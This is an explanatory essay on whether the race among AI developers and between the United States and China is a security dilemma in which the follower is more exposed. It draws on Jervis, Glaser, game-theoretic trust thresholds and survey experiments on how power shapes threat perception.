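# Whether competition among AI developers is a security dilemma with unequal vulnerability

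## What a security dilemma is and what the claim about AI says

In a security dilemma, many of the steps one actor takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The idea comes from international relations, where no higher authority protects one state from another. A state that fears attack buys arms. Its neighbour cannot be sure what the arms are for, so it buys some too. Both may end up poorer and more frightened, although neither wanted to fight.

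Writers on AI have since applied the idea to the race to build more capable systems. In one version of the argument, the rivals are unequal, and the smaller one (the follower) builds because it feels exposed to the larger one (the leader). On this view, the follower would build even with little hope of catching up.

### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma." In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) traced the problem to any setting in which groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group worries that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst, which makes the first group less secure in turn. Herz wrote about individuals and groups as well as states, which leaves open whether companies can face the same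 dilemma.

The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that people in wartime see only the enemy's crimes, but a historian writing much later often finds two parties, each half right, set against each other by a terrible predicament. In a 1951 book he argued that the trouble lies in the minds of leaders, who know that their own motives are peaceful but cannot feel the fear that others have of them. Booth and Wheeler (2008) say in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that for Herz fear creates a structure of conflict, while for Butterfield the fear grows out of a failure of understanding. Yet Butterfield thought that leaders had no prospect of overcoming this mutual suspicion, and Herz disagreed, as Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*.

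The standard definition comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis's main illustration was the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that large could also raid foreign coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

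When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that the risks were unequal. If the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British objection half correct. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but German colonies and trade had long been vulnerable to the British fleet, which the Germans knew well and the British often overlooked.

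The case resembles the claim about AI in that Germany, with fewer ships, had reason to feel exposed, and Britain, with more, read German shipbuilding as a threat. But Grey argued that Britain had more to lose from falling behind at sea than Germany did, so the weaker side is not always the more vulnerable one.

### Spirals and greedy actors

A spiral is a series of reactions in which each side arms out of fear and reads the other's arming as aggression. Jervis argued that leaders make this mistake because they do not see that their own weapons alarm others, and so do not see that others may be arming out of fear. They assume their rival knows they are harmless, and conclude that only an aggressor would object to their weapons. He found a clear example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars,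 and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no state without plans for aggression had cause to fear it.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) points out that a government has no logical reason to think worse of a rival just because it is unsure of the rival's motives. Drawing on the political scientist Andrew Kydd, Glaser adds that the government must also see some chance that the rival is already secure. In that case fear may not explain the rival's new weapons, so they count as evidence of ambition. A leading AI developer that fully understood how exposed a follower felt would therefore learn little about the follower's ambitions from seeing it build AI.

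Some rivals really are ambitious. Glaser separates security seekers, who want to keep what they have, from greedy actors, who want gains even when they are safe. He prefers "greedy" to the usual "expansionist" and "aggressive" because those terms don't distinguish greed from fear, which can also lead a state to expand. A greedy state can also want security.

Which policy works depends on whether a rival is frightened or greedy. In an essay for Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Booth and Wheeler describe two models that Jervis had set out in an earlier book. In the spiral model, both sides are frightened, threats deepen the fear, and reassurance can end the contest. In the deterrence model, one side is greedy, concessions encourage it to demand more, and only firmness contains it. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies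 the same division to American policy towards China and Russia. He writes that deterrence is the standard prescription against a greedy state, but that an insecure state requires a less simple response.

Mistaking an aggressive state for a frightened one can do great harm, as can the reverse. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their views about how the First World War had begun, thought Hitler wanted limited redress of legitimate grievances. Jervis wrote that their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but it helped destroy Europe. Herz had also used Nazi Germany as his example of a conflict driven by ambition rather than fear.

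Real rivals do not always fit one of the two models. Jervis later described the Cold War as a "deep security dilemma", in which the superpowers shared an interest in limiting nuclear weapons but their ideological contest ruled out lasting mutual security. Critics of the models also raised the case of a state that wants only security but believes it can be safe only if others are not. Reassurance would do little to change such a state's behavior.

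Scholars also disagree over whether the term still applies once one party is greedy. Randall Schweller, whom Glaser cites as a dissenter, held that it does not. For Booth and Wheeler, whether the term applies depends on what leaders have concluded. A government that has decided its rival is a definite threat no longer faces a dilemma but a "strategic challenge", even if its conclusion is wrong.

### Two games

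Game theory gives the difference between fear and greed a compact form. Two actors each choose whether to race or to hold back, which allows four outcomes:

- joint restraint, in which both hold back
- one-sided advantage, in which an actor races while its rival holds back
- a joint race
- being exploited, in which an actor holds back while its rival races

In the stag hunt, which Jervis took from Rousseau, hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who runs after a rabbit lets the stag escape. Each actor ranks joint restraint first, one-sided advantage second, a joint race third and being exploited last. Nobody wants to defect, but each may do so because another hunter might misunderstand the situation, fail to resist a passing rabbit, or doubt a third hunter. Voicing such a suspicion makes it more likely to come true, so the game is also called a trust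 dilemma.

The prisoner's dilemma swaps the top two outcomes of the stag hunt, so one-sided advantage comes first, joint restraint second, a joint race third and being exploited last. An actor in a stag hunt will hold back if it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, racing is the better choice whatever the other does, so an actor will race even if it is confident that the other will hold back. Jervis added that indefinite repetition softens this, since each side would then give up its own ability to defect if the other did the same.

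Security seekers tend to have the preferences of the stag hunt, but these can change. Glaser noted that a pure security seeker facing a greedy rival may come to value expansion as a means of protection, and it then ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. So the follower's preferences depend partly on what it believes about the leader. Some of Glaser's game-theorist colleagues objected to his argument because they thought payoffs should not change with the opponent.

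Officials have reasoned in these terms without the theory. Jervis reproduced a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis remarked that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

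He expected both sides to be more likely to hold back when they gain more from mutual restraint, when they gain less from exploiting each other, and when each is more confident that the other will hold back too. He thought the security dilemma depends more on how much a side loses by being exploited than on any other payoff.

### Four situations

Jervis identified two variables that determine how severe a security dilemma becomes. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether attacking or defending is easier. The second is distinguishability, or whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

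The offence-defence balance covers two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is 50 cents, a build-up of $100 draws a response of $50, which draws a further $25, and total spending levels off at about $200. If the answer is $1.50, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural stopping point. The second question is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb a blow. Jervis linked the first question mainly to arms races and the second to whether a crisis turns into war.

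Distinguishability is whether defensive arms look different from offensive ones. If they do, a security seeker can buy only defensive arms, and a rival that buys offensive ones reveals its aggressive intent. The two variables combine to produce four situations.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defensive from offensive arms** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A dilemma exists, but a milder one. Each side's arms add more to its own safety than they take from its rival's. |
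| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Offensive arms give warning of it. | Doubly stable. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Jervis thought that most of history belongs in the milder case at the top right, since fortifications usually favour the defender but armies can both attack and defend. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous case because leaders mistakenly believed that the next war would reward a quick attack. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argued that the powers would have been in the doubly stable case if they had understood this. Beliefs about a technology can therefore produce a severe dilemma that the technology itself does not justify.

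In Glaser's restatement, the security dilemma varies across places and periods because the two variables do, even though the absence of a world government is constant. States with compatible goals may therefore be driven to compete in one setting and be free to cooperate in another.

Rosato (2026) disputes this in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers are always under the dilemma, that it almost always makes them compete, and that the structure of the international system explains this better than offence-defence theory does. If Rosato is right, the United States and China are in a security dilemma with or without AI, so applying the label to their AI race adds little. Only the part of the claim about unequal vulnerability could still be informative.

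### The claim about AI

In an early application to AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) argued that the technology worsens the dilemma between the United States and China by adding uncertainty about how militaries will use AI and how powerful it will become. Either side might fear a surprise from the other. The argument did not involve inequality. Robert Trager, in Immerman and colleagues' collection, adds that today's technology races may heighten the dilemma because they affect national power more directly than much Cold War competition did. His clearest example of Cold War competition for status is the race to the moon. Governments also now respond to technologies that do not yet exist, because they can foresee what those technologies might do.

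The rivals are both companies and governments. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, and with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The American and Chinese governments also compete, partly through these companies. The United States leads China, but the order among companies is less settled, and a firm can lead one competitor while trailing another.

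The claim that unequal vulnerability drives this race has three parts, and any of them could be true without the others. The first is that the follower builds because it feels exposed. Evidence that it builds mainly for profit, prestige or conquest would count against this. The second is that the follower builds hard even when it is far from parity. This differs from the rival idea that contestants try hardest when they are close enough to win. The third is that the leader mistakes the follower's effort for a bid for dominance. Without that misreading there would be no spiral, though the follower might still be frightened and the race might still be expensive.

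For the whole account to hold, the AI race has to meet five conditions.

1. No authority can enforce restraint. This is Herz's starting point, and it plainly describes two sovereign governments. Companies live under laws, so for them it needs separate proof.
2. The rivals mainly want security. The more either of them is greedy, the more the contest calls for deterrence and the less reassurance can achieve.
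3. One side's capability threatens the other. A fleet that can blockade a coast meets this condition and bars on a window do not. Losing customers to a better product is not obviously a loss of security either.
4. Intentions are uncertain. Present goodwill does not settle the matter, because leaders cannot bind their successors.
5. Being behind costs one side more than the other, and this drives its conduct. The first four conditions describe an ordinary security dilemma between equals or unequals. The fifth needs evidence both of a real difference in exposure and of decision makers who act on it, since, as Jervis stressed, they respond to the vulnerability they feel, which may not match the vulnerability they have.

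## Why the more exposed rival needs more trust before it holds back

Jervis compared states with people to explain the strength of the fear of being exploited. People are easy to kill, so without police they would have to treat every stranger as a danger. States are usually harder to destroy, and Jervis quoted Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England, "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." In the stag hunt, a hunter who will starve without a meal today chases the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can stay at his post and see what the others do.

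Like the well-fed hunter, a state that can survive being cheated does not have to guess its rival's next move, because it can wait and respond. It can also keep fewer arms in peacetime, which frightens others less. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb argued that the United States had this kind of safety margin.

### Britain and Austria after 1815

After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had a much wider margin of safety than Austria. Britain was an island with a stable political system, so its leaders could take a relaxed view of small wars and revolutions on the Continent. If some power set out to overturn the whole order, Britain could wait until the aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop it. Austria, with strong neighbours all around it, would already be in grave danger by then. Revolutions abroad could also encourage unrest within Austria.

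The Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to intervene in the internal affairs of other states, which British leaders rejected. Austria also wanted the great powers to regulate most disputes together, while Britain preferred a looser system. Jervis concluded that Austria, unlike Britain, had to threaten or harm others to protect itself. Austrian policy would have looked aggressive to a small Italian state whatever Austria's motive.

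Britain's safety came mainly from geography. A state can also become hard to hurt by growing more powerful than everyone else, but Jervis thought this kind of safety does not remove the security dilemma. A very powerful state can exploit others from a position of safety, and if it would lose little from a breakdown in cooperation, others have little assurance that it will behave well. More vulnerable states become worried and arm. Jervis preferred that a state be able to survive being cheated but suffer badly in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

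How much an AI follower stands to lose depends on what a lead in AI is worth. Some writers think whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most mental work, could take over the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma. But if a lead is worth that much, the leader could also lose its independence by holding back alone. Both rivals would then have nearly everything to lose, and the main difference would be that the follower is more likely to lose it.

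### The trust threshold

Ranking the outcomes of a stag hunt does not show how much trust an actor needs before it holds back. For that, the payoffs need sizes as well as an order. Write CC for joint restraint, DC for racing alone, DD for a joint race and CD for holding back alone. Suppose an actor believes that its rival will hold back with probability *p*. If the actor holds back too, it can expect

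*p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD

If it races, it can expect

*p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD

Holding back is at least as good as racing when

*p* × (CC − DC) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (DD − CD)

CC − DC is what the actor throws away by racing against a rival that holds back. DD − CD is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold:

*p* ≥ (DD − CD) / ((CC − DC) + (DD − CD))

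The table applies the formula to a leader and to a follower in two different positions.

| | CC | DC | DD | CD | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| **Follower that racing would protect** | 4 | 3 | 2 | −7 | 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9 |
| **Follower that racing would barely protect** | 4 | 3 | −6 | −7 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |

The leader and the follower in the second row rank the outcomes identically, and both prefer joint restraint. They differ only in that holding back alone would hurt the follower far more. The leader will therefore hold back if it thinks the follower is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same, while the follower needs to be 90 per cent confident in the leader. If each were 80 per cent confident in the other, the leader would hold back and the follower would race, which the leader could easily mistake for greed.

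The trust threshold exists only if an actor prefers joint restraint to racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states would have this preference in a race to superintelligence, because such a race risks war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, an economy's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of that capability. No amount of trust is then enough to make an actor hold back, and unequal vulnerability matters much less, because even a well-protected leader would race.

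### Felt vulnerability

Leaders base this calculation on how vulnerable they feel. Jervis gave two reasons why one government might react more strongly than another to the same situation: it may be willing to give up more for extra security, or it may think the rival is more likely to do harm. A government that considers being exploited unacceptable has a higher threshold, and one that expects hostility has a lower estimate of *p*, either of which can lead it to race.

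Throughout the period after the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and in the early years it also gave up more for security. It kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness, while the British hoped that conciliation would turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Jervis saw no easy way to say how much security a state should seek. By seeking so much, France may have fed a spiral of hostility in the 1920s, but a government that seeks too little risks having too few arms and trying to conciliate an aggressor.

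Strong states can feel exposed too. Britain had the largest navy in the world when Winston Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, complained that small states were acquiring warships that diplomacy or duress might one day turn against Britain. "It is sport to them. It is death to us," he wrote. A gap in AI capability is therefore poor evidence of which side is more afraid. Experiments on how weakness and strength affect threat perception test this more directly.

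### Why the leader may race too

The follower's fear can make the leader race, even though the leader needs much less trust to hold back. Jervis noted that hunters are especially likely to defect if they know that one of them is starving. Suppose the follower needs to be 90 per cent confident that the leader will hold back before it does the same, while the leader needs to be only 50 per cent confident in the follower. If the leader knows the follower's threshold but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the follower is that confident, the leader races. The follower can work this out, which gives it better reason to doubt the leader.

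In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) worked out when peace survives this kind of second-guessing. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose whether to attack each other. If both know exactly what peace is worth, it can last if neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. If their estimates differ even slightly, each also has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. Peace then lasts only if the product of the two sides' CC − DC (how much better it is to stay peaceful than to attack when the other side is peaceful) is larger than the product of their DD − CD (how much worse it is to stay peaceful than to attack when the other side attacks). The model is about surprise attacks, but its payoffs have the same structure as those in an arms race.

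For the leader and the follower in the second row of the table, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 9 = 9, so both race. The condition holds exactly when the two trust thresholds add up to less than 1. A follower with a threshold of 0.9 would need a leader with a threshold below 0.1, which means the leader would have to lose more than nine times as much by racing against a restrained rival as by holding back against a racing one.

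The leader may pause even when the follower races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which this happens in a model that includes the danger of losing control of superintelligence.

Uncertainty about motives can also spread fear. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modeled governments that each know their own appetite for arms but not their rival's. A tiny fraction would arm whatever the rival did. Slightly less eager governments then arm because they might be facing one of these, which gives even less eager governments a reason to arm, and so on. Under some conditions every government arms, although nearly all would have preferred mutual restraint. This result depends on attitudes varying continuously. In an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which had only greedy states and security seekers, security seekers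 had no reason to arm if greedy states were rare enough.

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) gives a simpler version that explicitly includes the cost of being exploited, meaning the cost of being unarmed when the rival arms. Suppose that a government's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and that arming against an unarmed rival brings a gain of 1. One government in ten is then greedy enough to arm whatever its rival does. If the cost of being exploited is 5, the model's formula implies that a sixth of governments arm. At 9, half of them arm, and at 10, all of them do. The share of greedy governments stays at one in ten throughout, so the increase comes entirely from the higher cost of being exploited. This supports Jervis on the power of fear, but it does not test the effect of inequality, because both sides in the model face the same cost of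 being exploited.

### When matching does not buy safety

Vulnerability gives the follower a reason to race only if racing would make it less vulnerable. In the third row of the table, the leader is so far ahead that a joint race would leave the follower almost as exposed (−6) as holding back alone (−7). Racing therefore reduces the follower's loss by only 1, compared with 9 in the second row. Its threshold falls back to 0.5, so it needs less trust than the follower in the second row even though it is worse off.

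A follower that is far behind may have the most to fear, but it may also have the least chance of making itself safe by building AI. Fear can explain why it still builds hard only if some level of AI well short of parity provides real protection, perhaps by helping it detect attacks on its networks.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that inequality can even help keep the peace, because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one gains very little by striking first. But this works only if the weaker group keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. In related work, they found that defensive weapons can make the stronger country more tempted to attack, which fits Jervis's worry about powers that become invulnerable.

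Danger from the technology itself can also lower the threshold. Katzke and Futerman point out that the worse a joint race is compared with joint restraint, the less confident a state has to be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. In their example, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it, which it considers as bad as the catastrophe. A government that cares above all about survival would build, and would abstain only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. If building carried a 40 per cent risk, 60 per cent confidence would be enough.

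The effect is weaker if most of the danger comes from the rival's project, because a state that holds back alone would still face most of it.

### Cheaper answers than matching

A follower may be able to protect itself without matching the leader. Anything that reduces the harm from being exploited lowers the trust it needs before holding back. If the follower in the second row could raise its payoff from holding back alone from −7 to 0, it would need a probability of about 0.67, instead of 0.9, that the leader would hold back too. Jervis saw the same logic in a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they emigrated. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to rush out ahead of the others. So if a follower has good, cheap protection and still tries to match the leader, it probably either doubts the protection or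 wants more than safety.

Nuclear forces are the strongest protection of this kind. A state that can answer any attack with a devastating one keeps its sovereignty even if it falls behind in AI, unless AI can defeat its deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and hold that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine nuclear retaliation. The leader may even benefit from the follower's protection. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union had hardened missiles, although these would have reduced America's ability to coerce it.

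Cyber defence covers a narrower set of threats. It spares the follower from having to match the leader's AI only if defenders can manage with less capable AI than attackers have.

Allies can reduce the harm of being exploited by promising help. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that a promise of outside intervention can support peace even when the help would arrive late, because the victim of a surprise attack would lose less. When they left fear out of the model, delayed intervention made peace harder to keep, because attackers expected it to spare them a long and painful war. An ally of the leader may not need protection from it. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed.

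Copying suits a follower that can tolerate coming second. The follower lets the leader pay for the discoveries and then imitates them, for instance by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can develop their own AI and stay roughly level. If the improvement comes in a sudden leap, a copy may arrive too late.

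The follower may also control something that the leader needs. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished between sensitivity, which is how much a disruption hurts a country before it changes its policies, and vulnerability, which is how much the disruption still hurts after it has changed them. A country that loses its main supplier but can soon find another is sensitive but not very vulnerable. When two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one can use the imbalance as a source of power.

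Which country depends more on the other can vary from one good to another. China has relied on foreign technology for its most advanced chips, while the United States has relied on China for refined rare earths. Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, argues that inequality is a feature of a particular relationship rather than of a state. Two countries may be very unequal in military power but much less so economically, and research has cast doubt on the assumption that small states are generally more vulnerable than large ones.

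One side's dependence on a rival can reassure that rival. Ethiopia once asked for guarantees that the neighbouring Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the Territory replied that Ethiopia already had the best possible guarantee, because the Territory could not do without the revenue from the railway between them.

But Jervis did not think trade would reliably prevent war. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before they fought, and Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia was partly an attempt to secure supplies. Leaders may also resist dependence because it gives others leverage. A follower that loses access to advanced chips has a similar reason to make its own, so a leader that restricts supplies may encourage the effort it hoped to prevent.

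## Whether weakness or strength makes leaders feel threatened

Unless the follower's decision makers feel exposed, its greater exposure cannot explain why it races. Theories of international relations usually assume that the weak feel exposed. The realist scholar Kenneth Waltz wrote that the powerful "enjoy wider margins of safety" while the weak "lead perilous lives." Pomeroy (2025) tested this assumption in *The Damocles Delusion* and found instead that people who feel that their country is powerful see more threats.

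Drawing on psychology, Pomeroy expected a sense of power to make leaders more fearful. People without power watch those who control their fate and weigh new information carefully. Powerful people have less need to attend to others, so they rely more on gut feeling, stereotypes and existing beliefs, and quick judgements of this kind about rival states tend to be suspicious.

### A neighbour builds a bomb

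In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance the neighbour would eventually attack them with it. One group, chosen at random, read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour, and that a strike on its nuclear sites would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the programme. The other group read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike would have a 10 per cent chance of success. On ten-point scales, the powerful group rated the threat 0.25 points higher and their support for a strike 0.26 points higher.

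In May 2024 Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults. It added a third group, whose country was much weaker than its neighbour and whose strike had a 5 per cent chance of working. The table shows how the other groups differed from this weaker group, using figures from Pomeroy's *Supplementary Appendix* (2024).

| Question | Equal in power | Much more powerful |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions (7 points) | 0.08, not significant | 0.24 |
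| Other countries will soon build nuclear weapons too (7 points) | 0.08, not significant | 0.15 |
| Support for a strike (10 points) | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| Better to take risky military action now (7 points) | 0.14, not significant | 0.96 |

Americans who led a weak country saw about as much hostility as those who led an equal one. Only clear superiority made a difference, and it was small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

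The much larger effect on support for a strike has a simpler explanation than fear, since the powerful group's strike was likely to work and the weaker group's was not. Pomeroy attributes about three-quarters of this effect to intuitive thinking, but one of the three measures of it was agreement that risky military action now would be better than losses later. Someone who reasoned carefully about a 90 per cent chance of success might also agree with that.

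The design also limits what the experiment can show about followers. Pomeroy fixed the chance of attack at 10 per cent for everyone, to separate the feeling of power from the actual danger. Outside the experiment, a weak state may be frightened because a strong one is more likely to attack it or can do it more damage. The experiment removes the first reason. It shows that strength can add to fear when the danger is the same, but not whether followers are in more danger.

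Pomeroy also found evidence in the Chinese data that power magnifies existing suspicions. The effect of power on perceived threat rose with people's scores on a question about whether other countries have aggressive intentions towards China. But the appendix shows that, in the equal-power group, people with high scores saw much less threat than people with low scores. That would be strange if high scores meant more suspicion. If high scores meant less suspicion, then power increased perceived threat most among the least suspicious people, which is the opposite of Pomeroy's interpretation.

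Two smaller experiments fill gaps in the argument. In one, 984 Americans read about Chinese military exercises near Taiwan, and some of them had to answer within 20 seconds. The hurried group rated China a more serious threat, by 0.23 points out of seven, so quick thinking seems to increase suspicion. In the other, 269 Americans read that American power had either grown or declined over the past ten years. Those who read about growth agreed more strongly that the United States faces many security threats, by 0.33 points out of seven.

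The second result is relevant to China, which trails the United States in AI but has become much more powerful over recent decades. If rising power increases fear, a country in that position could feel threatened because its power is growing as well as because it is behind. But a sample of 269 Americans is weak support for that idea.

### Russian officials and Cold War documents

Pomeroy also used interviews conducted in Moscow in 2020 with 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators, military officers, journalists and business people. Those who thought Russia's influence and military strength had grown were more likely to call the United States a threat. Each extra point on Pomeroy's index of felt power roughly doubled the odds. They also rated NATO expansion as more dangerous and Ukraine as more hostile, each by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

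This pattern remained when Pomeroy controlled for military service, hawkish attitudes and ruling-party membership, but it is still only a correlation. Russian state media told audiences both that the country had recovered its strength and that the West was hostile, so people who trusted this account would hold both beliefs without one causing the other.

For the Cold War, Pomeroy analysed 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents, containing more than 142 million words. Many of the documents had been secret. The method places words close together if they tend to appear near similar words. Words for American strength, such as "strong" and "capable", were closer to words for a Soviet threat than words for American weakness were. The difference was 0.081 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. It was about the same for China and somewhat smaller for the Viet Cong. When Pomeroy blended in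 words associated with intuition, such as "feel" and "instinct", the difference shrank by nearly a third.

Some documents show American officials worrying about Soviet weapons even when they thought the United States was stronger. According to a 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy, the Soviet Union would be militarily inferior in almost any war, but its submarine missiles, missile defences and possible weapons in space were still a concern. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1970, President Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world, while a senior defence official worried that Soviet missiles could endanger American missiles and bombers.

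But officials who assess a rival naturally discuss both sides' strength in the same document, so the method cannot show whether feeling strong made them more afraid. Fear of being behind also shaped American policy, most famously in the mistaken belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

Pomeroy's *Hawks Become Us* links feeling powerful to a broader belief in force and deterrence, using five surveys in the United States, China and Russia and an experiment on Americans. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, similarly links quick thinking to standing firm and retaliating, and careful thinking to diplomacy. A leader that feels strong may therefore favour the deterrence model even when its rival is frightened and the spiral model fits better.

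### Studies that point the other way

Earlier experiments had different results from Pomeroy's, as Pomeroy acknowledges. David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero gave people different information about military strength and found that those on the stronger side saw less military threat, as the standard theory predicts. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that the military balance had no effect on support for attacking another country. Dustin Tingley found that rising and declining power had mixed effects, in experiments designed mainly to study whether states can trust each other to keep a bargain after power shifts.

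The fixed chance of attack may explain part of the disagreement. People who learn only that their country is weaker can infer that others are more likely to attack it, but people who have already read that the chance is 10 per cent don't need to infer this. If so, weakness frightens people mainly because it implies a greater chance of attack, while strength has a smaller, separate effect of making them more suspicious.

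### How Americans and Chinese read each other

Studies that use hypothetical countries leave out the history between real ones. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States, using data from 2016. According to Abbe (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Perceiving a Competitor*, both Americans and Chinese thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively in scenarios set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Jervis considered this misreading central to a spiral.

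The Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than the Americans viewed Chinese intentions. China was the weaker country in 2016, so this fits the claim that the follower feels more exposed. But the experiment did not vary power, and the two groups also differed in their news media, schooling and national history, so it cannot show that weakness caused the difference.

The researchers also asked some people to consider the other side's view first. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate because they saw the American step as a sign of weakness. People who already think a rival is hostile may imagine a hostile plan in more detail when they take the rival's view.

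Other experiments that Abbe reviews suggest that the setting matters as much as nationality. Students in Zhejiang province sent a partner more money after taking the partner's view in a cooperative game, but less in a competitive one. In a simulated arms race in Canada, pairs reached peaceful outcomes more often when both players were good at seeing the other's view, but less often when they had more empathy, meaning feeling for the other player. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* found a large increase in support for international treaties among American independents and moderate Republicans, but little change among many other Americans.

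In an earlier study by Daniel Ames and colleagues, also in Abbe's review, American adults said they would prefer less military activity in the South China Sea, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate while the United States held back. In terms of the two games, they saw themselves as playing a stag hunt and the Chinese as playing a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes this has little reason to hold back, however secure their own country is. Americans who thought Chinese people were similar to themselves were more likely to think they had the same peaceful preferences.

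Such beliefs are hard to shift. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear weapons, or how each side's fear increases the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The results suggest that telling people about changes in weapons or trade is not enough, but they do not refute Jervis's view that such changes matter, because a survey prompt is much weaker than a real change.

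American attitudes toward China have also changed since 2016. Abbe cites polls in which the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. By 2026, 27 per cent viewed China favourably, up from 14 per cent in 2023, but 71 per cent still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe thinks Americans may now respond more like the Chinese participants in the experiment.

### From survey respondents to leaders

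Most of these respondents were ordinary adults who answered online and had nothing at stake, whereas leaders have intelligence reports, advisers and years of experience. But *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of results from political elites and members of the public who had received the same experimental treatment, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the differences between them. Advisers may not correct a leader's errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and revised their estimates less when they received new information.

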